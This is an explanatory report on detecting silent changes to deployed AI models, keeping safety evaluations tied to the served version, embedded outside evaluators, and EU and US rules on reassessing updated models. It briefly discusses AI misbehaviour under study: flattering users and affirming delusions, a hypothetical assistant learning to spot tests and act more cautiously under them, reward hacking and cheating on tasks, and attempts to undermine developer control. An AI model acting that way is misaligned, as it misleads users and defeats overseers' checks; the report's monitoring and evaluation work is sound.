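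OpenAI's clean record is fairly good evidence that its API endpoints were steadier than average. At the average rate, its 19 endpoints would have had about six changes, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.25% if changes occurred independently. OpenAI may still change endpoints occasionally, since a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes a year would also be consistent with the record. The record also covers only the API, and ChatGPT's everyday model changed several times in the second half of 2025.

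A model can change on one provider's service but not on another's. Between June and December 2025, the researchers detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, but none in the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on OpenAI's own service.

The live monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory tests. With a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly tests of 189 endpoints would produce more than 200 false alarms a day, so Chauvin and colleagues did not use the permutation test here. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and reported a change only if the distance between them exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. A distance of 1.0 means token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. A light retraining could easily stay below that, so the count of 37 changes is probably too low.

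Nobody outside the companies knows what caused these changes. The researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

### Limits and alternatives

Log-probability tracking detects that something changed but not what. New weights, a new system prompt and a different graphics processor can all change the log probabilities. In one case on Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts text into tokens.

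The method also depends on providers returning the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, and only 164 (23%) returned probabilities. Providers can also make the checks harder by requiring longer outputs. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider could also recognise the one-letter requests and return stored numbers, although it would risk its reputation.

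Model equality testing needs only the text of the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from an API and from a reference copy of the model. Their test then compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets:

distance² = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within each set. If both sets come from the same model, the average similarity between them should also be about 0.60, which gives a distance near zero. If the similarity between them is 0.50, the squared distance is 0.60 + 0.60 − 1.00 = 0.20. Random reshuffling then shows how often chance would produce a distance that large.

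With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against various alterations, so it typically detected them about three times in four. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of the endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper, tested whether this approach could detect quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. For a smaller model, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, about what guessing would achieve with a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, because different serving software can change the answers.

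A third method is to run the same benchmark again and again. This is the easiest to interpret, since a falling score means that the model is answering more questions wrongly. Chauvin and colleagues compared all three methods on their altered models, using 100 algebra questions as the benchmark. The middle column shows how often a method gave a changed model a higher distance than an unchanged one, where guessing would score 50%:

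| Method | Changed model ranked higher | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Repeated algebra benchmark | 87.8% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 67.0% | $146 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is not. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of requests an hour. Following all 189 endpoints for a year would cost about $26, or $0.14 each. At least one project that monitored models with benchmarks has stopped because of the expense. DailyBench tested five models four times a day at a cost of $5 a day, and its creator ended it after 40 days.

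A small hourly check can show when something has changed, and a larger test can then show whether the change matters. A single fine-tuning step may set off the hourly check without making any difference a user would notice.

### Testing whether values have changed

The clearest outside evidence of a change in values concerns GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user for 20 turns, starting from one of 14 opening messages. In one, the user has slept two hours, believes lifts stopping at the right floor are a sign, and asks for a plan suited to this state.

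Graders marked each response for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and four helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The researchers tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with a run from mid-August. Both runs used the same 14 openings, with GPT-5 as the grader. Harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October.

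Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal. A difference in how the two teams ran the test is also unlikely to explain it, because GPT-4o's alias gave about the same results in both tests. The exact size of the reversal is less certain, because human graders also scored the October conversations, and in their scores helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by only 2.6 to one.

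Kirgis and colleagues do not identify the cause, but OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 Instant on 3 October is a likely candidate. The alias pointed to the version then in use in ChatGPT, and the retraining targeted this kind of conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the new version with that of 15 August. The figures are the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules, except in the last row:

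| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Statements of intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Wrong answers to factual questions | 49% | 52% |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores do not reflect performance in ordinary conversations. Still, OpenAI's figures and the outside test agree on the direction of the change. If the retraining was the cause, OpenAI had announced it, but the model's API name stayed the same. Someone who cited the August results in November would have described a model that had since been replaced.

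An API test can also misrepresent how the app behaves on the same day. In the October tests, GPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the ChatGPT app as through the API, and scored 7.4 for harmful behaviour in the app compared with 12.7 through the API. The router may be one reason, because it could send sensitive conversations in the app to another model. For GPT-5 the differences were smaller and in the opposite direction, with slightly more harmful behaviour in the app. An auditor who tested the API in August and the app in October could therefore mistake a difference between the two services for an update.

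Other researchers have compared versions that developers released under different names. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Naser that traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. *Value Portrait* (2025) found only small differences between three versions of GPT-4o, though their scores for benevolence and some other values gradually declined. The chat version, ChatGPT-4o, differed more, scoring 0.06 on universalism, or concern for all people and nature, while the GPT-4o versions scored between 0.26 and 0.47. Mistral Small's values changed sharply between versions.

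*The Moving Target* tested three generations each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trust. The average change between neighbouring generations was well above the paper's expected level for unchanged models. These comparisons help show how far values can move between releases, but generations also differ in many ways besides post-training. The comparisons can't reveal silent updates, because the developers had announced every version.

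### How false alarms arise

Random variation is the simplest source of false alarms, and some models vary much more than others. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical moral questions and found that Claude models gave the same answer 97.5–98.8% of the time after two to four weeks, while a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. A change in 10% of answers would therefore be a warning sign for the Claude models but normal for the GPT model. The study also found a case in which behaviour drifted under an unchanged model name, but it did not establish what had changed on the provider's side.

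Small tests are especially easy to misread. Chishti and colleagues report that database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of a silent change in the infrastructure. They ran each prompt only three to five times. Suppose a model never changes and fails such a test 10% of the time. It has a 59% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 41% chance of failing at least once in the next five, so this pattern would appear in about 24% of comparisons. An infrastructure change is possible, but these results are weak evidence for it.

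Sometimes quality does fall, but for reasons other than retraining. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. One misrouted up to 16% of requests, and another inserted stray characters into answers. The API itself had not changed. A user who suddenly sees odd characters or worse answers may think the model was badly retrained.

Such a fault could mislead a careful tester. Suppose a model normally fails 5% of test questions, but fails 25% when the provider sends them to the wrong servers. If this happens to 16% of questions, the overall failure rate is 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 25% = 8.2%. With enough questions, the tester would correctly find that the service had become worse, but could wrongly conclude that the weights had changed.

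Product settings can have the same effect. When OpenAI accidentally shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's "Extended" reasoning time in January 2026, a test in ChatGPT could have found worse answers from the same weights. A tester can narrow down the cause in several ways:

| Possible cause | Useful check |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Repeat the test with new questions, and measure how often the model disagrees with itself |
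| Server fault | Test again over several days, and try the same snapshot through another cloud service |
| Changed system prompt or setting | Compare the app with the API, where the tester controls more of the instructions and settings |
| New weights | Look for a new snapshot or release note, and see whether the change persists after the other checks |

None of these checks is conclusive. A server fault can last for weeks, and another cloud service may have added its own filters. An outsider can often tell that a service has changed but needs the provider to explain why.

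### What businesses can do

Knowing whether its application still works is usually more important to a business than knowing why a model changed. The first precaution is to use a fixed snapshot instead of an alias. When the provider retires the snapshot, the business can test the successor before switching to it.

It then needs a set of test questions based on its own work. Chishti and colleagues recommend starting with explicit requirements, which they call production contracts, and sorting the tests by what could go wrong. For a tool that writes code, they suggest requiring that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, all structured data have the right format, and no code break the security rules.

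Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, and dividing the prompts into categories proved useful. The code for databases and logins was stable across models, but the responses to structured data tasks varied. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped the requested data in an extra layer. A person could fix either problem in a minute, but a program expecting a particular format might stop working.

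The thresholds should also be based on a realistic number of tests. If a model breaks no security rules in 100 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 200 independent questions per version, a business would have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in failures from 5% to about 13%, but would probably miss a rise to 7%. Most businesses can't run thousands of tests for every requirement, so it makes sense to run most of their tests where a failure would be expensive.

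The last part of the proposal is a compatibility gate, an automatic check that blocks a new version until it meets the requirements. If the new version fails, the business can change its prompts, keep the old snapshot or use another model. The gate should record the snapshot's name, the date and the settings, so that staff can later tell which version they approved. Developers' own test results also need to be matched to a version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) states that its scores are for the version of 26 February 2026 and that OpenAI is "continually iterating" on its models. OpenAI announced another change to GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March, so the scores may not apply to the model after that change.

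A gate can't stop changes to the filters or servers around a snapshot that the business already uses. To detect these changes, the business can run a smaller version of the test set every day and track log-probabilities where the API allows it. It can also limit what a changed model can do. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) suggests letting a customer service assistant draft the explanation for a refund while a separate check decides whether to pay it. If an update made the assistant too eager to please, customers might receive some overly generous messages, but the company would not automatically pay every refund they asked for.

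## Keeping evaluations and audits attached to the current model

A safety report describes the version that its writers tested, and the developer may replace that version before the report comes out.

### How long a report stays current

Suppose an outside evaluation starts on the day of a release and takes E days, and the developer updates the model every T days. The finished report then describes the live version for this share of the time:

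1 − E/T

If E is longer than T, the report never describes the live version.

An evaluation that takes 28 days leaves 51% of GPT-4o's median 57-day interval between updates (1 − 28/57). If the interval were 22 days, the median for ChatGPT's everyday model in early 2026, every report would arrive after the next update.

Evaluators can do better if they get access before the release. With L days of early access, only E − L days of work remain afterwards, so the share rises to 1 − (E − L)/T:

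| Early access | Update every 57 days | Update every 22 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 0% |
| 14 days | 75% | 36% |
| 28 days | 100% | 100% |

Real intervals are uneven, so a median can mislead. The gaps between changes for ChatGPT's free users ranged from 8 to 63 days, with a median of 28. For a 28-day evaluation, putting the median into the formula gives no coverage, but adding up the covered days gap by gap gives 27%, because half of the gaps were longer than 28 days. Two weeks of early access would raise this to 58%. Without early access, counting only the changes that clearly involved new weights gives 54%.

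The calculation optimistically assumes that someone evaluates every version. But it also understates how long reports stay useful, because it counts a report as worthless once the next version arrives. A business that uses a fixed snapshot through the API can rely on a report about that snapshot long after the chat app has switched to a newer version.

Early access costs money if the developer holds back a finished update while evaluators test it. In the simple model of timing, where an update is due after ten weeks, the old AI model would lose $4.8 million over the next four weeks and its replacement would lose $0.8 million. Waiting those four weeks would therefore cost about $4 million, compared with $5 million for the update itself.

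### How long real evaluations take

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has published enough dates to compare the 28-day example with real work:

| METR's work | Starting point | Publication | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | Review began on 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 63 |
| Risk report on four companies' internal models | Assessment began on 16 February 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 92 |
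| Review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Models as they stood on 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 |

The examination itself was often much shorter than the whole process. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had an assessment window of 28 days, and METR published it 64 days after the window closed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern. METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements after 19 days and a draft after 39. It delivered the final versions after 52 days and published them 11 days later.

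The developer therefore hears of problems well before the public does. This matters most when the evaluators disagree with the developer. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. By the time the public could read this, Anthropic had released two more Opus models.

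Evaluations of a single model can be published much sooner relative to its release. METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day the limited preview began and 13 days before paying users got the model. OpenAI had given METR the final checkpoint (the saved weights at the end of training), so the evaluation was current from the start. Because METR had tested software tasks, its results remained useful for Codex after OpenAI updated only the Chat version of Sol on 6 August.

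Dates in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggest that early access has helped evaluations come out sooner after a model's release. METR's evaluation of GPT-4o is dated 7 August 2024, nearly three months after the model came out and five days before OpenAI gave the ChatGPT version new weights. Its evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are dated the day each model was released.

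A checkpoint from weeks before release gives evaluators more time, but the developer may keep training it. For o3, OpenAI gave outside testers both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). With both, testers can run long experiments on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important ones on the final version. If the results differ, they know the early findings no longer apply.

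Contracts can add to the delay. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require testers to get written approval before publishing and to treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This is reasonable, because a published way around a safeguard would help attackers. But if OpenAI fixes the fault by retraining, the published report will describe an outdated model. A short note on which findings the fix addressed, and whether the evaluators had checked it, would keep the report useful.

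### Is the tested model the one in service?

A report published on time can still leave readers unsure which version of a model it describes. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard of how well nine companies let outsiders follow changes to their models. Its 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, cover topics such as version names, retirement notices and safety evaluations. One person scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access. A second checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so another rater might have judged borderline cases differently.

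The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points, with 23, and Meta had the fewest, with 8. These totals say little about whether a report matches the served model, because a generous notice period before retiring a model can earn more points than naming the version tested. The answers to individual questions are more revealing:

| What the company does | Companies |
|---|---|
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
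| Repeats its safety evaluation for major releases | 6 of 9 |
| Names the exact version evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served model is the one evaluated | 0 of 9 |
| Says which dated snapshot its chatbot uses | 0 of 7 with a chatbot |

Most of these companies test their models and publish results, but there is no chain of custody, meaning records that follow a piece of evidence from one holder to the next. Here, those records would link the tested weights to the published results and then to the model that answers a user.

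OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but it doesn't specify which API snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced each result. An auditor who got a worse result than OpenAI's could not tell whether OpenAI's test was flawed or had used another version.

Anthropic is the only company that gets partial credit for keeping its evaluations attached to the current model. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Taking the highest score is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger, but that score may not describe the model customers use.

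Even when an API returns a model's exact name with an answer, customers have to rely on the company's statement, because they have no public way to check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are the ones that were evaluated.

Outsiders who want to run their own tests may also face legal obstacles. Six of the nine companies have terms that may restrict benchmarking (comparing models on standard tests). Cohere prohibits it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to build competing products, which could extend to some benchmarking. The scorecard counts both kinds of clause the same way, though a restriction on competing products is much less of a threat to a university researcher. Anthropic used such a restriction in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.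 Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for benchmarking done in good faith for research or auditing.

A model can also remain available after its developer retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. An auditor who stopped monitoring the model in April would have missed the customers who still used it through Amazon.

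### Identifying versions by their content

Part of the chain already exists at Replicate, a company that hosts models. It identifies each version with a content hash, a short code that software calculates from the files themselves. The same files always produce the same code, and changing even one number in the weights produces a different one. An evaluator records the hash with the test results. Months later, anyone can check whether the version in service still has that hash, and can send new questions to the old version if it doesn't.

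A company can point an alias at new weights, but those weights won't match the old hash. Someone has to calculate the hash from the actual files to detect the mismatch.

Outsiders can't recalculate a closed model's hashes because they don't have its weights. OpenAI could publish hashes for GPT-6 without revealing the weights, but outsiders would still have to take OpenAI's word for them. A trusted evaluator with access to the company's servers could calculate the hashes and confirm them publicly.

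It would also help to publish separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the filters:

| Part of the service | Hash in the safety report | Hash in service now |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7f3a | 7f3a |
| System prompt | c210 | 98be |
| Filters | 41d9 | 41d9 |

In this invented example (real hashes are much longer), the auditor can see that only the system prompt has changed and concentrate on the behaviour it affects. The hashes don't show how large the change is, because correcting a spelling mistake changes the hash as completely as rewriting the prompt. Until such records exist, log-probability tracking can give some evidence of a change without the company's help.

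### What still holds after a small update

Once auditors know that a model has changed, they need to decide which old findings to keep. Findings about what a model cannot do tend to last longer than findings about what it chooses to do:

| Earlier finding | After light retraining | After a change to the system prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out a dangerous task | Probably holds if a short test shows no gain in ability | Probably holds, unless the model also gets new tools |
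| It refuses harmful requests | Needs a new test, since even harmless training data can weaken refusals | Needs a new test in the affected service |
| It does not flatter users | Needs a new test | Needs a new test, since prompts can strongly affect tone |
| Training did not reward deception | Holds only for the old training | Holds |

METR's review of the February risk report relied on the durability of the first kind of finding. It concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". That conclusion would also cover a later update that left the model no more capable, whatever its name, but it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable.

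The same review shows that a developer loses useful evidence by replacing a model after four weeks instead of leaving it in use for months. METR thought Anthropic's own evidence, mainly a survey of 16 employees, was inadequate. It accepted the conclusion partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Findings about ability also go out of date sooner when models improve faster. In a letter to a UK parliamentary committee, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland reported that METR had found Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025 (White, 2026). At the new rate, an evaluation margin that used to last a year would last about six months.

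Some measurements are too uncertain to reveal a small change. METR measures software tasks by how long they would take a person, and it estimated the task length at which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Even with cheating counted as failure, the error range was 5 to 40 hours. An update could double the task length the model can handle without producing a clear difference on this test.

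For very small updates, mathematics gives a firmer limit. Suppose the developer measures drift between the old and new versions' answers with the KL divergence, as in reinforcement learning. By a result known as Pinsker's inequality, the rate of any behaviour on the same prompts can change by at most

√(drift / 2)

With a drift of 0.02, the limit is √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A model that gave dangerous answers 1% of the time could give them up to 11% of the time, though most behaviours would change far less. Guaranteeing a change of at most one percentage point would require a drift of 0.0002 or lower.

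This guarantee is useful after a tiny adjustment but not after ordinary post-training. The formula allows every answer to change once drift reaches 2, and drift in Anthropic's early assistant could approach 100. The guarantee also covers only the kinds of prompts on which the developer measured drift. Most updates therefore need new tests of behaviour, even if the old tests of ability are still valid.

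### If models learn while people use them

As updates become continuous, the share of time during which an evaluation report describes the deployed model falls to zero. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes this argument about continual learning, in which a model's weights change during use. A safety institute tests model M, but users later use M′, then M″, and no version stays deployed long enough for anyone to finish testing it.

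The Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. CodeBot could change in three ways:

- It learns more about attacking software, because security researchers legitimately discuss the subject with it.
- It refuses less. Users who object to a refusal usually have harmless reasons, so learning from their satisfaction gradually teaches the model to give in.
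- It learns to recognise formal, systematic questions as tests and becomes more cautious when it meets them.

Nobody in this story attacks CodeBot or intends the changes. The second change is the most plausible, given how easily training on harmless examples weakened refusals in experiments. Testing CodeBot constantly might not solve the problem either, because if CodeBot also learns from the test conversations, it may get better at passing the tests without becoming safer.

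Cursor's five-hour cycle brings a commercial product close to this. A 28-day evaluation of its Composer model would span about 134 versions. But Cursor still trains separate versions and runs automated tests before releasing each one, a step missing from the CodeBot story. A developer that wanted continual learning could collect changes for a few hours and test the result before serving it. The problem would then again be one of very frequent updates. Outside evaluators would still be too slow to keep up, but the developer would have tested each version.

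The Initiative suggests several remedies, including logs of what a model learned in use and a limit on how far it may drift from the evaluated version before someone must test it again. The formula above shows how strict such a limit would have to be if it were the only safeguard. Another remedy is to check after each batch of learning that the mechanisms inside the model that produce its refusals are still intact. This could reveal damage before it shows in the model's answers, but the Initiative acknowledges that researchers don't yet have mature methods for tracking these mechanisms as a model changes.

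### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers began bringing outside evaluators into their companies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late to catch dangers that arise while a company uses an unreleased model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see through an API.

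Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can no longer veto what METR publishes, as it could during the review that spring. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

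OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, listed in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

| Evaluator | Scope | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, at first | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed |
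| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | Training runs | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not met the promise. Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

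Transluce will see at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but it can't publish results about such models. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will get the unredacted findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Fuller access doesn't guarantee that the public learns more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers. White accepted in December that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

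Some critics doubt that such arrangements can work at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point is the strongest, because Anthropic compares the arrangement to government examiners working inside banks, and a bank can't remove its examiners. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, which eliminates one source of pressure but doesn't protect its access.

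When a model is updated often, the main advantage of working inside the company is that evaluators can examine things that change more slowly than the weights. ChatGPT's free users received fifteen versions over 448 days. Evaluating each one for 28 days would have taken 420 days, and every report would have come out at least four weeks after the release. A finding about how OpenAI chooses its reward signals, or about what its tests miss, could apply to many versions in a row. Transluce's assessment fits this purpose best, because if it leads OpenAI to improve its tests, OpenAI can run the better tests on every later update.

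But OpenAI's assessments are still one-off projects with fixed subjects. Apollo's team will stay for four months, long enough for the everyday model to change about four times at its recent pace. The team's task is to look for attempts to escape control, so it doesn't cover a new habit of flattering users or mishandling their distress. METR's access at Anthropic is better suited to following a series of updates because it is meant to be ongoing, though six people can't examine every release closely. They could more easily check on release day which version the company tested, whether it is the one being released, and which earlier findings METR still stands behind.

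## Deciding when an update needs a new safety assessment

Nobody can fully reassess a model every few weeks, so laws and company policies call for a new assessment only after certain updates. The criteria vary, such as the computing used, the gain in ability or a change in behaviour.

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. A developer retrains its chatbot with a thousandth of the computing used to train the original model. The new version scores the same on tests of ability and refuses the same harmful requests, but it praises 30% of the bad plans users propose, up from 5%. GPT-4o similarly became more flattering in April 2025.

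### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to keep assessing systemic risks for as long as they offer a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model remains the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main pre-training run. Retraining therefore doesn't legally create a new model, but the developer must still keep assessing the existing one.

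The guidelines also contain a compute threshold, which applies only when another company modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than one-third of the original training compute. If the original training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. The flattering update would use 6 × 10²², about 300 times less than the threshold, so a company that made this update to someone else's model would not become its provider under this test.

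The law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), dates the final guidelines to 18 July 2025 and expects them to change over time. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), dates them to 18 July 2026. The 2026 date is probably a mistake, but it could reflect a revision, so the one-third figure is worth checking before relying on it.

For a developer's own updates, the most detailed rules are in a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask developers to explain in a Model Report why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". One example is that the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances have changed or will change materially",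 and the Code mentions further post-training as a possible cause. Propensities are a model's tendencies, so this wording covers values as well as abilities. (Affordances include the tools and computing power a model can use.)

If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update to the report, the developer must complete a full risk assessment "before the change is made available on the market". The developer can reuse earlier findings that still apply.

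The flattering update could fall outside this rule in two ways. First, the developer might argue that flattery has little to do with systemic risk. The Code's list of propensities includes misalignment with human values and a tendency to manipulate or deceive, though it doesn't name flattery. The Code also gives public mental health as an example of a risk to consider. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would find it hard to dismiss the connection, though the word "materially" leaves room for dispute.

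The developer might also not know that the model has become more flattering. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. A developer without such a test may have no grounds to update its report until after the release, when the Code allows it "a reasonable amount of time".

The Code partly makes up for this by requiring lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Developers choose these points, for example by time, stage of development or training compute. A small retraining would not reach a trigger point based only on training compute, but a test that measured flattery could catch the change if it ran monthly or before every release.

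Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if the model's abilities and tendencies haven't changed, so a marked rise in flattery would rule out the exemption. But the requirement may not cover an everyday chatbot, which may not be among its developer's most capable models. The median time between clear changes to ChatGPT's weights was also only 63 days, so about three changes could happen between reports.

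The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but models already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the news site EUbusiness. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The first decisions about what counts as a material change may therefore stay private.

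The number of models covered is also likely to grow. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the strictest rules. Bertuzzi (2026) warned in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU was relying on a 2023 threshold that tens of models would soon pass.

### California and New York

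California's SB 53 leaves much more to the developer. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. These duties are already in effect, according to the National Law Review.

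The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". A developer could choose a test based only on ability, which would miss the flattering update. But outsiders can read the test and compare it with what the developer does. The law also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

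Even a developer that counted the flattering update as substantial would not have to assess the flattery. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. A million users each losing money on a bad plan would not count as such an incident. The developer could publish a new report that listed the model's languages and intended uses and repeated the earlier findings on catastrophic risk, without mentioning flattery.

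The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so small updates can add up to push a model over the threshold. A model trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would reach exactly 10²⁶ after ten retrainings of 10²³ operations each. The eleventh could bring it under the law without any sudden change in ability or behaviour.

California must review its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The state does not have to clarify what "substantially modified" means as part of this review.

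New York's RAISE Act uses the same test but is not yet in force. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended section, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, while California's version does not include the words "in detail". Developers will still write their own tests for updates, but this requirement may make those tests clearer.

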